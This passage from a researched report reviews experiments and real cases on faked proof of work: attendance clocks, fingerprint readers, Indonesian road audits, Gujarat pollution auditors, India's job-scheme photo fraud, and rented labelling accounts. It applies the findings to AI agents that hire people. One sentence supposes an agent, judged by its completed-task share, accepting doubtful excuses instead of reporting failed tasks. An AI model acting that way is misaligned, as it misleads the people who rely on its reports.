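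The state also offers women cash and goods for giving birth in an institution, and staff at the health centres sometimes keep these or demand a share. Women in areas with readers knew of about 7% fewer of these benefits than women elsewhere. They also received about 7% fewer, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that staff were making up for their longer hours by charging patients more and diverting their benefits, but they inferred this from the pattern of payments, and nobody saw staff do it.

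If it is right, the fingerprint readers had the kind of side effect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. But the readers recorded neither the benefits nor the tablets, yet women became more likely to get their tablets. Being at work gave staff more opportunity both to help patients and to overcharge them.

### Officials who did not use the data

The lack of enforcement is striking because the state had come up with the system, raised the money and built the software. At one of the first training sessions, an officer from headquarters told staff that she was reluctant to deduct their leave or pay. When centres were visited, the doctors in charge had received the previous month's attendance report only about half the time. At one point, the government forgot to pay the phone bill and the system shut down.

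The programme's director held three video conferences to reprimand the sub-district officers about poor attendance. The daily fingerprint records show no improvement afterwards. When the researchers asked these officers to rank their health centres from best to worst, the rankings were unrelated to attendance.

Officials said they were afraid of losing staff, and the trial gave them some reason to be. Doctors and nurses in the centres with fingerprint readers were less satisfied with their holidays and with the location of their workplace. New nurses, technicians and pharmacists were less likely to join those centres, which ended up with about 3% fewer of them. Doctors were no more likely to leave, but the readers had hardly affected them, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have come to work more or resigned if the government had enforced its rules. Senior officials ended the pilot,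 saying that nobody at any political or administrative level was willing to impose the penalties.

### Fingerprints in tuberculosis clinics

The third trial tested whether fingerprinting makes records more truthful, as well as whether it gets people to come to work. Operation ASHA, a charity, treats tuberculosis in poor urban areas of India. Treatment takes six months, and patients are more likely to finish if a health worker watches them swallow each dose. The charity's workers earned about 5,600 rupees ($90) a month plus bonuses for finding new patients. J-PAL's *Connecting the dots from detection to cure* reports that the charity also judged them on how many patients completed treatment. The workers therefore had reasons to invent new cases and to hide that a patient had stopped coming.

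*Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality* (Bossuroy, Delavallade and Pons, 2019) studied 65 areas across four states, each with one health worker. Workers in 34 areas, chosen by lottery, received a tablet with a fingerprint scanner, and the rest kept using paper cards. Workers with tablets scanned a finger when they arrived and left, and their patients scanned one at each visit. The tablet sent the records to the charity's headquarters in Delhi every day by text message, and the system alerted the worker when a patient missed a dose.

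J-PAL's *On Track* (2020) reports that 5.5% of patients in the areas with scanners interrupted their treatment, compared with 7.3% in the comparison areas. Interrupting treatment meant missing two months of doses or not completing four months. The share of patients who took their medicine in person rose from 54% to 68%. Workers were present at 67% of surprise visits instead of 60%, and they made more home visits to patients who had missed a dose. Cure rates did not change measurably, perhaps because so few patients interrupted treatment even without the scanners.

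The researchers measured misreporting by checking the charity's records and the government's tuberculosis registers against their own patient interviews and independent visits. A register was wrong, for example, if it showed no interruption for a patient who had abandoned treatment. With the scanners, over-reporting of new cases was 20% lower and under-reporting of interruptions was 25% lower.

These reductions leave most of the misreporting in place. A scan proves a particular person came to the clinic, but not that the person has tuberculosis, which may partly explain why over-reporting fell only modestly. The figures do not distinguish deliberate forgery from careless paperwork. Bossuroy and colleagues describe the change as a decrease in forgery, and the bonuses make that plausible, but an automatic system would also reduce honest mistakes.

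The improvement in the government registers is more informative than the improvement in the charity's database, which was expected because scans went directly into it. In both groups, the health worker still submitted a patient's treatment card to the government at the end. Workers with scanners apparently filled in those cards more truthfully, possibly because they knew their employer could compare them with the scans.

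### Why these workers did not find another way round

The Udaipur trial supports the prediction that harder-to-fake proof leads to more excuses. The Karnataka trial shows that supervisors can ignore a limit on excuses, and that better data do not make managers willing to punish workers. In the tuberculosis clinics, however, the records improved. The researchers checked whether workers were instead avoiding patients who seemed likely to drop out or searching less for new ones, and found no sign of either.

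J-PAL's explanation is that the scanners made the job easier. Workers no longer had to check paper cards by hand to see who had missed a dose, and the share who worried about an excessive workload fell by half. Their income dropped by about 7%, or $7 a month, because more accurate records brought fewer bonuses, yet they were no less satisfied with their jobs. The easier work seems to have mattered more to them than the money. Five months after the scanners arrived, more than three-quarters of the centres were still using them. The Udaipur clock, by contrast, had no benefit for nurses and could cost them pay.

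It probably also mattered whether the employer could act on the records and benefited from doing so. Operation ASHA received the records, set the bonuses and paid for every invented patient, so it saved money when the records improved. In Udaipur, Seva Mandir collected the evidence but could not act on it, and the officials who could act received only complaints when they did. Seva Mandir could act on the evidence it collected about its own teachers, and those gains lasted for years.

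The health workers also couldn't produce the proof by themselves, because faking a patient's visit required another person's finger. A nurse, however, could get an exemption from a supervisor who preferred to avoid an argument.

These explanations come from comparing trials that differed in many ways. The tuberculosis workers worked for a charity, while most of the nurses had permanent government jobs, and losing part of a bonus is less serious than suspension. No trial randomly varied how freely supervisors could grant exemptions, so it is uncertain how much of the difference that would explain.

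People hired by AI agents can make versions of both excuses the Udaipur nurses used, by blaming a crashed app or a closed street. A verifier on a marketplace doesn't have to placate colleagues or fill vacant posts, but the health officials in Udaipur also gave way because their superior was satisfied with a scheme that looked intact on paper. If a company judges its agent by the share of tasks marked complete, the agent will score better by accepting a doubtful excuse than by reporting that nobody visited the shop.

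## Experiments that changed who checks and how often

The Udaipur time clocks and the Karnataka fingerprint readers gave officials better evidence, but the officials mostly chose not to act on it. Other experiments made audits more likely, changed who paid the auditor, or let workers know that a supervisor had looked at what they sent in. Most of these also compared people's reports with someone else's measurements, so they come closer than the attendance trials to showing how much false reporting goes on and how much of it a check prevents.

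### Who cheats when monitoring loosens

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, experimentally varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff. According to the summary in *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*, only employees with a less positive attitude towards their employer shirked more when monitoring fell. The basic deterrence model instead predicts that everyone will cheat more once checks become rare enough.

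This resembles the die-rolling experiments, in which many people passed up money they could have gained by lying. It also suggests that people's reluctance to lie depends partly on whom they are lying to. But the researchers could assign monitoring by lottery but not attitudes, so good treatment may not be what kept the loyal staff honest. Instead, people inclined to cheat may think worse of their employers.

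A worker on RentAHuman has no particular reason to feel loyal to a stranger's software, and one who has done a job and never been paid may feel some hostility. If the call-centre result carries over, these workers will respond more than salaried staff to how often their work is checked.

In the call-centre experiment, each increase in monitoring also achieved much less than the one before. A company that checks nothing may therefore gain a lot from checking a few jobs, but much less from checking the rest.

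### Auditing every road in Java

The best evidence on audit probability comes from Indonesia. In 2003, villages in Java were preparing to surface dirt roads with money from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the sand, rocks and gravel, hired labourers, and accounted for the money afterwards. The team could steal by claiming more rock than the trucks had delivered, or by charging for labour that neighbours had donated.

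Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits would reduce this theft in 608 villages. Normally the government's audit agency visited about 4% of projects. After the villages received their allocations but before they began building, some learned that the agency would certainly audit them and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. These villages were chosen by lottery in whole subdistricts rather than one by one, because officials might also have worried about auditors visiting the village next door.

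To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken sent engineers who had nothing to do with the audits. They dug ten holes at random points in each road, measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel, and calculated how much material the road contained. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and labourers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads from measured amounts of material to see how much disappears without theft.

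About 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with it, a fall of nearly a third. The result for the road alone is slightly uncertain, and one version of the analysis gives a fall of only 4.8 percentage points. When Olken included the culverts and retaining walls that villages built alongside the roads, the fall was about 9 points in every version.

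The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. The auditors visited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, to show that the threat was real, and visited the others only after Olken's engineers had finished. Theft fell about as much in the villages still waiting for their first visit as in those already visited.

### Why a certain audit left a fifth of the money missing

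Every village expected an audit, yet 19% of the money still disappeared, because an audit does not always catch a fake. In the earlier model, *p* is the chance of catching one, which differs from the chance that somebody checks. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly lapses in procedure. Half the villages had not kept the daily expenses ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked some receipts. Few if any of the findings would have supported a prosecution.

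Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist also had less money missing according to the engineers, so the auditors weren't simply incompetent or bribed. They could tell roughly where money was missing but couldn't prove it. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement looks suspicious, for example, but somebody may have lost it.

Most of the punishment was therefore embarrassment and the possible loss of votes. In audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%. Olken did not randomize election dates, so this comparison is weaker than the main one, but it fits the prediction that checks work better when getting caught has worse consequences.

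The villages also avoided falsifying the figures that were easiest to verify. Even without the audits, reported prices were close to the true ones, and nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Anyone can ask a quarry what a truckload of gravel costs, but checking how many truckloads went into a road requires digging it up. A rubric that requires a worker to report a shop's address and opening hours has a similar weakness if only the address is easy to look up.

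### More jobs for relatives

The auditors examined the accounts and the road but didn't check who had worked on it. Olken asked people in a household survey whether they had earned money on the project and whether they were related to the officials in charge. About 30% of households had someone who did paid work on it. The guaranteed audit raised the chance of a paid job by about 8 percentage points more for relatives of village officials than for other people, and by about 14 points more for relatives of the project's head.

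One explanation is that officials who could no longer take as much cash gave their families wages instead. Another is that officials who expected an audit wanted reliable workers and trusted their relatives to turn up. Olken leans towards the first. Officials who wanted reliable workers should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, whom neighbours could hold to account, but there was no clear sign that they did. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the relatives who got those jobs may have been qualified for them.

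Even on the worse interpretation, the audits left the village better off, because a nephew paid to shovel gravel contributes more to the road than rock that never arrived. The engineers found more material in the ground, so hiring relatives had not simply replaced stealing materials. But an employer who measured only what the auditors measured would have missed the change in hiring.

### Asking villagers to do the checking

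Olken also tried a cheaper check. To receive each instalment of the money, the project team had to explain its spending at a village meeting. These meetings were officially open to everyone, but people in Java consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decided who got one. In about a third of the villages, chosen separately from the audits, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 extra invitations. In another third, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form to return in a sealed box.

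The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, roughly 40% more, and villagers returned many comments. But overall missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points, depending on the analysis, but did not reduce missing materials, which made up far more of the budget. A labourer who finds that the project charged for a day he worked unpaid has a personal reason to complain, while no particular person loses when the project uses too little gravel.

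Comment forms helped only when they bypassed the village leadership. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points where schoolchildren took the forms home, but did not fall where neighbourhood heads handed them out. The comments on the forms the heads distributed were more favourable, apparently because the heads had chosen people who would say nice things. As in the Paraguayan trial, the people being monitored helped choose the witnesses.

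A later reanalysis was more hopeful about villagers. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), whose paper *Monitoring Corruption* shares its main title with Olken's, separated the villages with a guaranteed audit from those without. They found that the invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending, but only in villages without a guaranteed audit. They suggest that villagers make less effort to watch a project when they expect professionals to do it. Olken's averages would hide this by combining the two groups. The explanation is plausible, but dividing an experiment into smaller groups years later makes it easier to find a pattern that arose by chance. A simpler possibility is that the audits had already removed the theft that villagers could have stopped.

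### Auditors who worked for the polluters

Unlike in Java, where the government chose and paid the auditors, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own. From 1996, the most heavily polluting plants had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

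But a factory could shop around for an auditor who would give it a good report, and an auditor known to be lenient would get more work. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies often have the same conflict of interest, as would a firm that an AI developer hired to audit its models. In Gujarat, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, and people in the business said some cost as little as 10,000. Visiting a plant three times and analysing the samples properly cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

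Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put about half of them into the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
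- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

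Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at plants under the old system, without having warned the auditors that this could happen. This let the researchers compare false reporting between the two systems.

### How often the auditors' readings were false

Under the old system, the problem was clearest in the readings for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but in the repeat readings 59% of plants were above it. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. They apparently thought a number just under the limit was the safest to invent. They even reported some very clean plants as dirtier than they were, presumably because making up a number cost less than taking a reading.

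Fabrication by auditors may not explain the whole gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, much as the Pakistani doctors could travel to the clinic for an inspection they knew about. Emissions also vary from week to week. But it would be hard for so many plants to land in such a narrow band by adjusting their boilers. Together with the low prices, this pattern points to a good deal of fabrication.

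Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings met the standard, but the auditors had reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. If they rarely reported violations at plants that met the standard, they passed roughly two-thirds of the actual violations. That share is the false acceptance rate, as the term was used for the shop, of a verifier hired by the worker.

Under the new system, the gap between reports and repeat readings shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. The same rough calculation suggests that auditors now passed about one violation in seven. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

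Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked for the central fund, so the new system didn't merely attract more honest firms. This also counts against the idea that a verifier is either trustworthy or not, because these firms reported differently depending on who paid them and who might check.

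The new system didn't lead plants to avoid the audits either. About 30% of plants failed to submit a report in a given year, often claiming that the rules did not apply to them, and the share was similar in both groups. In Udaipur, by contrast, excuses became more common when nurses were monitored.

### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because those plants discharged cleaner water. Part of this difference comes from several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue for keeping those readings because the same plants had long records of violations.

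The share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which cut their emissions but often stayed above the limit. This fits the regulator's behavior. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of nearly one plant in ten. The dirtiest plants therefore risked the most from a truthful report and had the most reason to clean up once they could no longer buy a false one. If the regulator had been as reluctant to act as the health officials in Karnataka, honest auditing might have made the records accurate without reducing pollution.

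### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked?

All the plants in the new system got the whole package, so we can't tell from the lottery what random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor who gets a flat fee but still depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take the fee, skip the measurements and accept a bribe.

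Auditors in the new system reported more pollution than the others from the start, before the bonus began. At that point everyone received the same fee and nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy, so the other parts of the system must have had some effect. The readings these auditors reported then drifted down, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus is the obvious explanation, though anything else that changed for these auditors at the turn of the year could also have caused the jump.

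The bonus also probably could not have worked without some other motive. The researchers estimated that doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results, but the best rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees higher than the worst. An entirely selfish auditor would have done better to make up the numbers and accept the lowest rate, unless that also risked losing future work or a licence. Some auditors may have preferred to do the job honestly once the fee covered it.

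The researchers found tentative signs that the repeat visits had a separate effect. Some auditors had recently had a reading repeated at one of their ordinary plants, where they had thought this couldn't happen. They became more accurate at their other ordinary plants, apparently because they now expected that readings could be repeated there too.

A 20% recheck rate is also a bigger threat than it sounds to someone who does the job repeatedly. If a company rechecks one job in five at random, a worker who fakes one job has an 80% chance of escaping a check, but one who fakes ten has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. For the one-off $25 shop visit, a 20% chance of a recheck that always exposes faking deters it only if a worker who is caught would lose at least $45 on top of the pay. The Gujarat firms could lose their licences and other clients if they were caught.

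### Letting remote workers see that someone had looked

The workers most like those AI agents hire took part in an experiment in northern Kenya in 2015. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* describes how a research project gave 113 herders smartphones and paid them to photograph the land and record whether each picture contained grass, trees or bushes. They earned 5 to 40 cents a submission, for up to ten a day. The app recorded where and when they took each picture, and the project paid only for pictures taken in daylight and at least an hour apart.

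Pay did not depend on the quality of the photograph or the accuracy of the description. The project had said it would dismiss people for poor work, but it received more than 100,000 submissions, too many to check each one closely, and it never dismissed anyone. Some workers may have misreported grass on purpose, because they had heard in training that the data might help direct emergency aid. In 70% of the cases where workers misreported grass, they left out grass that was there.

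The researchers divided the workers at random into three groups. A supervisor phoned 34 of them every five days to say how many pictures had arrived the previous day and how many they had marked as showing grass. Another 34 got the same call, but the supervisor also told them how many of their grass labels seemed right or wrong and how many pictures were poor, and reminded them to avoid blur and stand well back. The remaining 45 got no calls. Pay was the same for everyone. People on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged a large sample of the pictures.

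Workers who heard an assessment sent a smaller share of blurred or badly angled pictures than workers who got no calls, by about 7 percentage points (the average was 11%). The share with other faults, such as bad lighting, fell by about 4 points from an average of 20%, although the supervisor had never mentioned these faults. The assessed workers were also less likely to quit. The number of pictures per day, which the project already paid for, did not clearly change.

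The plain calls made no measurable difference to quality. Evidence that somebody had looked at the pictures and formed an opinion seems to have mattered, whereas hearing from a supervisor, or hearing a total that any computer could have counted, was not enough. An automatic message confirming that a worker's photo has arrived is more like the plain call.

The assessments did not improve the grass labels, probably because the supervisor's own judgments of grass were unreliable. Dry grass is hard to tell from bare earth in a photograph, and the outside judges often disagreed with one another too. Accuracy improved among workers who later described the calls as helpful, and if anything worsened among those who found them confusing. This comparison was not randomized, and workers who were already doing well may have liked the calls more. Still, a herder standing in a field of grass might understandably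 ignore a supervisor who insists from a photograph that there is none.

The researchers favour job satisfaction as the reason workers took more care with things that earned them nothing, since people who hear about their work feel that it matters. They argue against learning because the improvement weakened after the calls stopped. In the assessed group, blurred or badly angled pictures rose from 7% during the calls to 11% afterwards, close to the 13% among workers who had never had a call. That is evidence against a lesson learnt once and remembered, but the same pattern would appear if the calls regularly reminded workers to hold the phone still, or if workers feared dismissal less once the supervisor seemed to lose interest. The experiment can separate the effect of assessment from that of mere contact, but it can't separate the effect of being watched from that of being advised.

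There was no sign among the Kenyan workers of the damaged trust that de Rochambeau reported among Liberia's best truck drivers. A driver with a tracker learns that the manager wants to know where the truck is, while the workers who got the Kenyan calls also heard when they had done something right.

### Comparing the checks

| Experiment | Change in checking | Main response | Effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
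| Call centre | Monitoring became looser or tighter | More shirking under loose monitoring, but only among staff with a poorer view of the employer | Not studied |
| Indonesian roads | Audit probability rose from 4% to 100% | Missing spending fell from 27.7% to 19.2% | More paid jobs for officials' relatives |
| Gujarat auditors | Random assignment, central pay, repeat readings and an accuracy bonus | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% | Plants polluted less, and no more of them skipped the audit |
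| Kenyan remote workers | Supervisor phoned with an assessment | Blurred or badly angled photos fell by 7 points | Other photo faults fell, grass labels did not improve |

False reporting fell much more in Gujarat than in Java, even though the engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings while the Indonesian auditors visited every village. The kind of check is a likely reason, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The colleges took the same measurement at the same chimney, so a false reading would not match theirs. The Indonesian auditors inspected the road and the paperwork, but they did not have the engineers' samples, which showed how much rock was missing. For the map company, sending a second person to try the shop door would be equivalent to the Gujarat check, while inspecting the first worker's photograph more closely would be more like going through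 the receipts.

Cheating moved elsewhere less than the record of the Udaipur nurses would suggest. The clearest example of displaced cheating is the hiring of relatives in Java, and even that has another possible explanation. In Kenya, workers also made fewer errors of kinds nobody had mentioned, perhaps because taking care with one part of a photograph tends to improve the rest. This would fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's case of activities that help each other. But researchers can find displaced cheating only where they look for it, and Olken found the hiring of relatives because he surveyed households about it.

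The experiments differ in how precisely they identify what worked. In Java, the lottery changed only the announced audit, so the audit and the public reading that came with it caused the fall in theft. In Kenya, the plain calls isolate the value of an assessment. The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest evidence that auditors report more truthfully when they are independent, adequately paid and rechecked. It doesn't show how they would respond to independence alone, so a company that copied only the random assignment would not know whether it would work.

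Checks like these can pay for themselves when enough money is at risk. An audit in Java cost about $335, or 4% of a typical project's cost, and prevented about $468 of theft. The Kenyan calls cost about 84 cents each and, by the researchers' estimate, saved $1.24 in wasted payments for every dollar spent. Calling once every five days about a whole day's pictures kept the cost down. If a shop job costs $25 and a visit to recheck it costs $10, rechecking one job in five would add 8% to the total bill.

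None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether the checkers would stay honest. The Javanese villages each dealt with the auditors once or twice, and Olken warns that officials who met the same auditors year after year might learn how to bribe them. He suggests rotating auditors frequently, or auditing less often with heavier penalties. Assigning auditors at random made such deals harder in Gujarat, but the auditors there knew the scheme would last only two years.

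## Faked proof in systems already in use

In most of the experiments, researchers followed no more than a few hundred schools, clinics or villages for a limited time. Much larger systems now pay people based on photographs, interview records and identity checks, and in some of them there are clear cases of people faking this proof. These cases show how people fake proof when money depends on it and nobody is running a study, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

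### Attendance photographs in rural India

A 2005 law known as MGNREGA guaranteed rural households in India 100 days of paid manual work each year. PIB's *Historic Operationalisation of the VB–G RAM G Act Across All Rural Areas* (2026) announced that a new law replaced it on 1 July 2026 and raised the guarantee to 125 days. By 24 September, the new scheme had 108.8 million active workers and had provided about 317 million person-days of work, according to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026).

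Local officials record attendance with a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, which became compulsory in 2022. India's Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament that the app takes two photographs at the worksite, one at the start of the day and one at the end, each stamped with the time and location. The Udaipur schools used a similar routine, but there a charity handled the photographs from 57 schools and nobody broke the seal on a camera.

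On 8 July 2025 the ministry wrote to the states about "misuse and manipulation" of the app. Down to Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists seven problems from the letter. They don't all point to fabrication, and the second column below gives possible explanations for each. (A muster roll is the attendance register that determines wages.)

| Problem the ministry listed | Possible explanations |
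|---|---|
| Photographs unrelated to the work | Fabrication, or someone uploading the wrong file |
| Old photographs in place of live ones | Fabrication, or work that took place but that nobody photographed at the time |
| Number of workers in the photograph differs from the number recorded | Names of absent people on the roll, or workers outside the frame |
| Numbers of men and women don't match the record | Absent or substitute workers, or a clerical error |
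| The same photograph on several muster rolls | One crew counted more than once |
| Morning and afternoon photographs don't match | People leaving after the first photograph, or substitutes |
| No afternoon photograph | Work ending early, no phone signal, or an official not bothering |

Most of these needed no technical skill, and anyone comparing the pictures with the register could have noticed them. The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay* adds that some officials had submitted photographs of photographs. Such crude fakes suggest that for several years few people were checking the pictures, and deterrence theory predicts widespread faking when few people check.

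### Checking every photograph by hand

The ministry ordered the states to set up monitoring cells at state, district and block level (a block is a subdivision of a district). The cells had to check every photograph and attendance record, using existing staff. This partly undid the automation the app was supposed to provide.

The checking is feasible. Spending ten seconds on each of the new scheme's roughly 3.7 million person-days a day would occupy about 1,300 people full-time across the country. A greater difficulty is that the cells belong to the same administration as the officials who upload the pictures. Health officials in Udaipur and Karnataka had good evidence of absence and often chose to excuse it. A reviewer at a desk also sees only what the field official chose to send, so the check is not independent.

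The ministry also tightened the rules on pay. Workers would get half a day's wages if one photograph was missing and nothing if both were. If poor coverage stopped one upload in ten at random, honest workers would lose 10% of their wages on average. The ministry said it was developing a rule that would prevent officials from generating a wage list without both photographs. If workers then got nothing for a day with only one photograph, their average loss would rise to 19%, because both uploads would succeed on only 81% of days.

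Workers had already protested in Delhi in 2023 to have the app scrapped. National Herald's *Congress hits out at Centre over ‘operational problems’ in MGNREGA’s NMMS app* reports the criticisms of Jairam Ramesh, a Congress politician and former rural development minister. He argued that the app excluded real workers whose photographs would not upload, while fake workers could turn up twice a day to pose. Ramesh is a political opponent of the government, but both complaints are plausible. The Udaipur visitors found the same weakness he described in the second, when teachers photographed at the start and end of the day were missing in the middle.

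A worker who loses wages this way often can't do much about it, because an official holds the phone. In the simple model of cheating, one person does the job, produces the proof and collects the money. In the Indian scheme these can be three different people, so a dishonest official can harm an honest worker, or split the money with someone who never came to work.

### Two hundred thousand duplicate photographs

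A much larger case emerged in Rajasthan, the state that includes Udaipur, when the new scheme was less than two months old. At a meeting on 21 August 2026, central and state officials discussed roughly 256,000 duplicate photographs in the system that verifies workers' faces. About 205,000 came from one desert district, Jaisalmer. webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) gives totals by place, and two places, Pochhina and Myajlar, account for half of the district's duplicates.

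Five teams then visited the areas, and in most of them found neither workers nor any sign of work. Hemant Swaroop Mathur, who led the state's team, said there were reports of payments for work that nobody had done. An empty site doesn't prove that nobody worked there the week before, but a missing road or pond is harder to explain. The investigation was still in progress. Mathur also said officials had rejected a significant number of the entries, so the duplicates can't all be counted as false acceptances.

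Mathur suspected that somebody had built a copy of the official app that bypassed its controls. People had also reportedly marked attendance from outside the 50-metre zone around the worksite, although the app is supposed to work only inside it. If so, the location record was no more useful than the photograph. Unlike the trackers in the GPS trials, the app ran on a phone held by the person who had a reason to cheat.

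A tool like this can make each fake cheaper. In the shop example, each fake takes the worker $1 worth of effort. A counterfeit app might cost, say, $2,000 to develop, but if people use it for 50,000 attendance records, that is four cents per record. No single worker would build one to avoid a $15 trip, but someone who could sell it to hundreds of workers might. An online marketplace with a standard form of proof would give that seller many potential customers.

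### Face checks and a new app

Verifying faces did not prevent the duplicates. A face match can confirm that a picture shows the registered worker, but an old photograph of that worker will also pass. Face matching alone lacks *liveness detection*, which tries to establish that a living person is in front of the camera at that moment.

The government launched an upgraded app on 23 October 2026. Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that it combines AI face verification with liveness detection, security checks on the phone and measures against cloning. The app can also record attendance offline, so fewer real workers should lose pay because they have no signal. Separate software flags reused or suspicious photographs. Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the rural development minister, said that officials now hold back wage lists and payment orders until they have verified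 the entries.

Officials therefore still have to act on what the software finds. The government had already said in July that AI would flag irregularities without automatically approving or rejecting projects, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026). This protects honest workers from a faulty algorithm, but it also allows the kind of leniency that made the fingerprint readers in Karnataka ineffective.

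It is too early to tell whether the new app works. Four days after the launch, the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia (2026) reported that the state of Chhattisgarh had yet to introduce it. The New Indian Express' *Attacking poor's rights while invoking Lord Ram* (2026) reports that in mid-October Ramesh had publicised a press report of a cloned app. The Avenue Mail's *Congress slams BJP over MGNREGA attendance scam* (2026) reports that in November he pointed to a new case in Sant Kabir Nagar, a district of Uttar Pradesh, after an earlier one in nearby Gorakhpur. It is unclear whether anyone there had got past the upgraded version.

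### A delivery that existed only in a picture

The duplicates in Jaisalmer were apparently old photographs of real people, but workers with an image generator don't need an old photograph. In late December 2025 Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, posted on X that a driver for the delivery company DoorDash had accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted what looked like an AI-generated picture of the food at Hobart's front door. DoorDash said it had investigated, permanently removed the driver's account and compensated the customer.

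The fake failed because the customer was an independent check on the delivery. Customers know whether their food arrived and have good reason to complain if it didn't. A company that pays for a picture of a shop has nobody in that position. Its own customers might eventually notice that the map is wrong, but by then the worker has the money, and the error wouldn't prove that the worker faked the picture, because an honest report could also have gone out of date.

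Recipients can also lie to get a refund, by claiming that food never came or sending a doctored picture of a spoiled meal. The platform then has to choose between the accounts of two people who both gain by lying. Many figures on AI-generated receipts and refund photographs come from companies that sell software to detect them. These figures are often the share of *detected* fakes that involved AI, which can rise because people fake more with AI, because the software gets better at spotting AI fakes, or because older kinds of fraud decline.

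### Accounts that change hands

Hobart suspected that whoever sent the picture was using a hacked account. If he was right, DoorDash's ban fell mainly on the account's real owner. People can also use someone else's account with the owner's agreement, including for online work that trains AI models, such as writing answers, rating a chatbot's replies or labeling images. Platforms for this work check a new worker's identity and sometimes test their skills. In 2025 Business Insider reported that people used Facebook groups to trade accounts that had passed these checks, including accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI.

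People may buy an account because the platform doesn't recruit in their country, pays people there less, or has rejected them. The seller gets money for an account they no longer use, or a share of the earnings. No document is forged, because the seller passed the identity check with their own face and passport, but the check doesn't establish who does the work afterwards.

Nearly a third of the eligible listings on RentAHuman asked for proof of identity. A requester may want it to know that the worker is qualified or trustworthy, and to have somebody to hold responsible. Renting an account undermines both purposes. In the shop example, a worker who stood to lose an account worth $50, besides the $25 fee, would stay honest if the verifier caught 19% of fakes. If the worker can replace the account for $20, the verifier must catch 31%. The seller's good rating may also persuade the requester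 to check less.

But a rented account doesn't mean the work is fake. The person using it may label images carefully, perhaps better than the owner would. Counting every shared account as fake work would be misleading, just as it would be to count a forged receipt as a fake trip when the person really went. It is reasonable to worry more when the task depends on who does it, such as when a platform wants a qualified doctor to answer a medical question.

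### Why caught cases don't give a rate

The Indian numbers can't be turned into a rate of faking. Dividing Rajasthan's 256,000 duplicates by the 317 million person-days of work gives 0.08%, but the duplicates are one kind of fake in one state up to August, while the person-days cover all the work in the country up to late September. Counting duplicates also misses other fakes, such as those of a dishonest official who photographs a different group of passers-by each morning.

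Officials in Jaisalmer may have been much more dishonest than those elsewhere, and the teams' visits support that, but the concentration there doesn't prove it. They may also have been lazier about faking, and so more likely to be caught by software that searches for repeated pictures. Jagran's *VB G-Ram G में फर्जीवाड़े का नया तरीका* (2026) reported in late November that Rampur, another district of Uttar Pradesh, had no known cloned-app cases but was stepping up its monitoring of 113,000 registered job-card holders. It is unclear whether nobody there had used such an app or nobody had found one in use.

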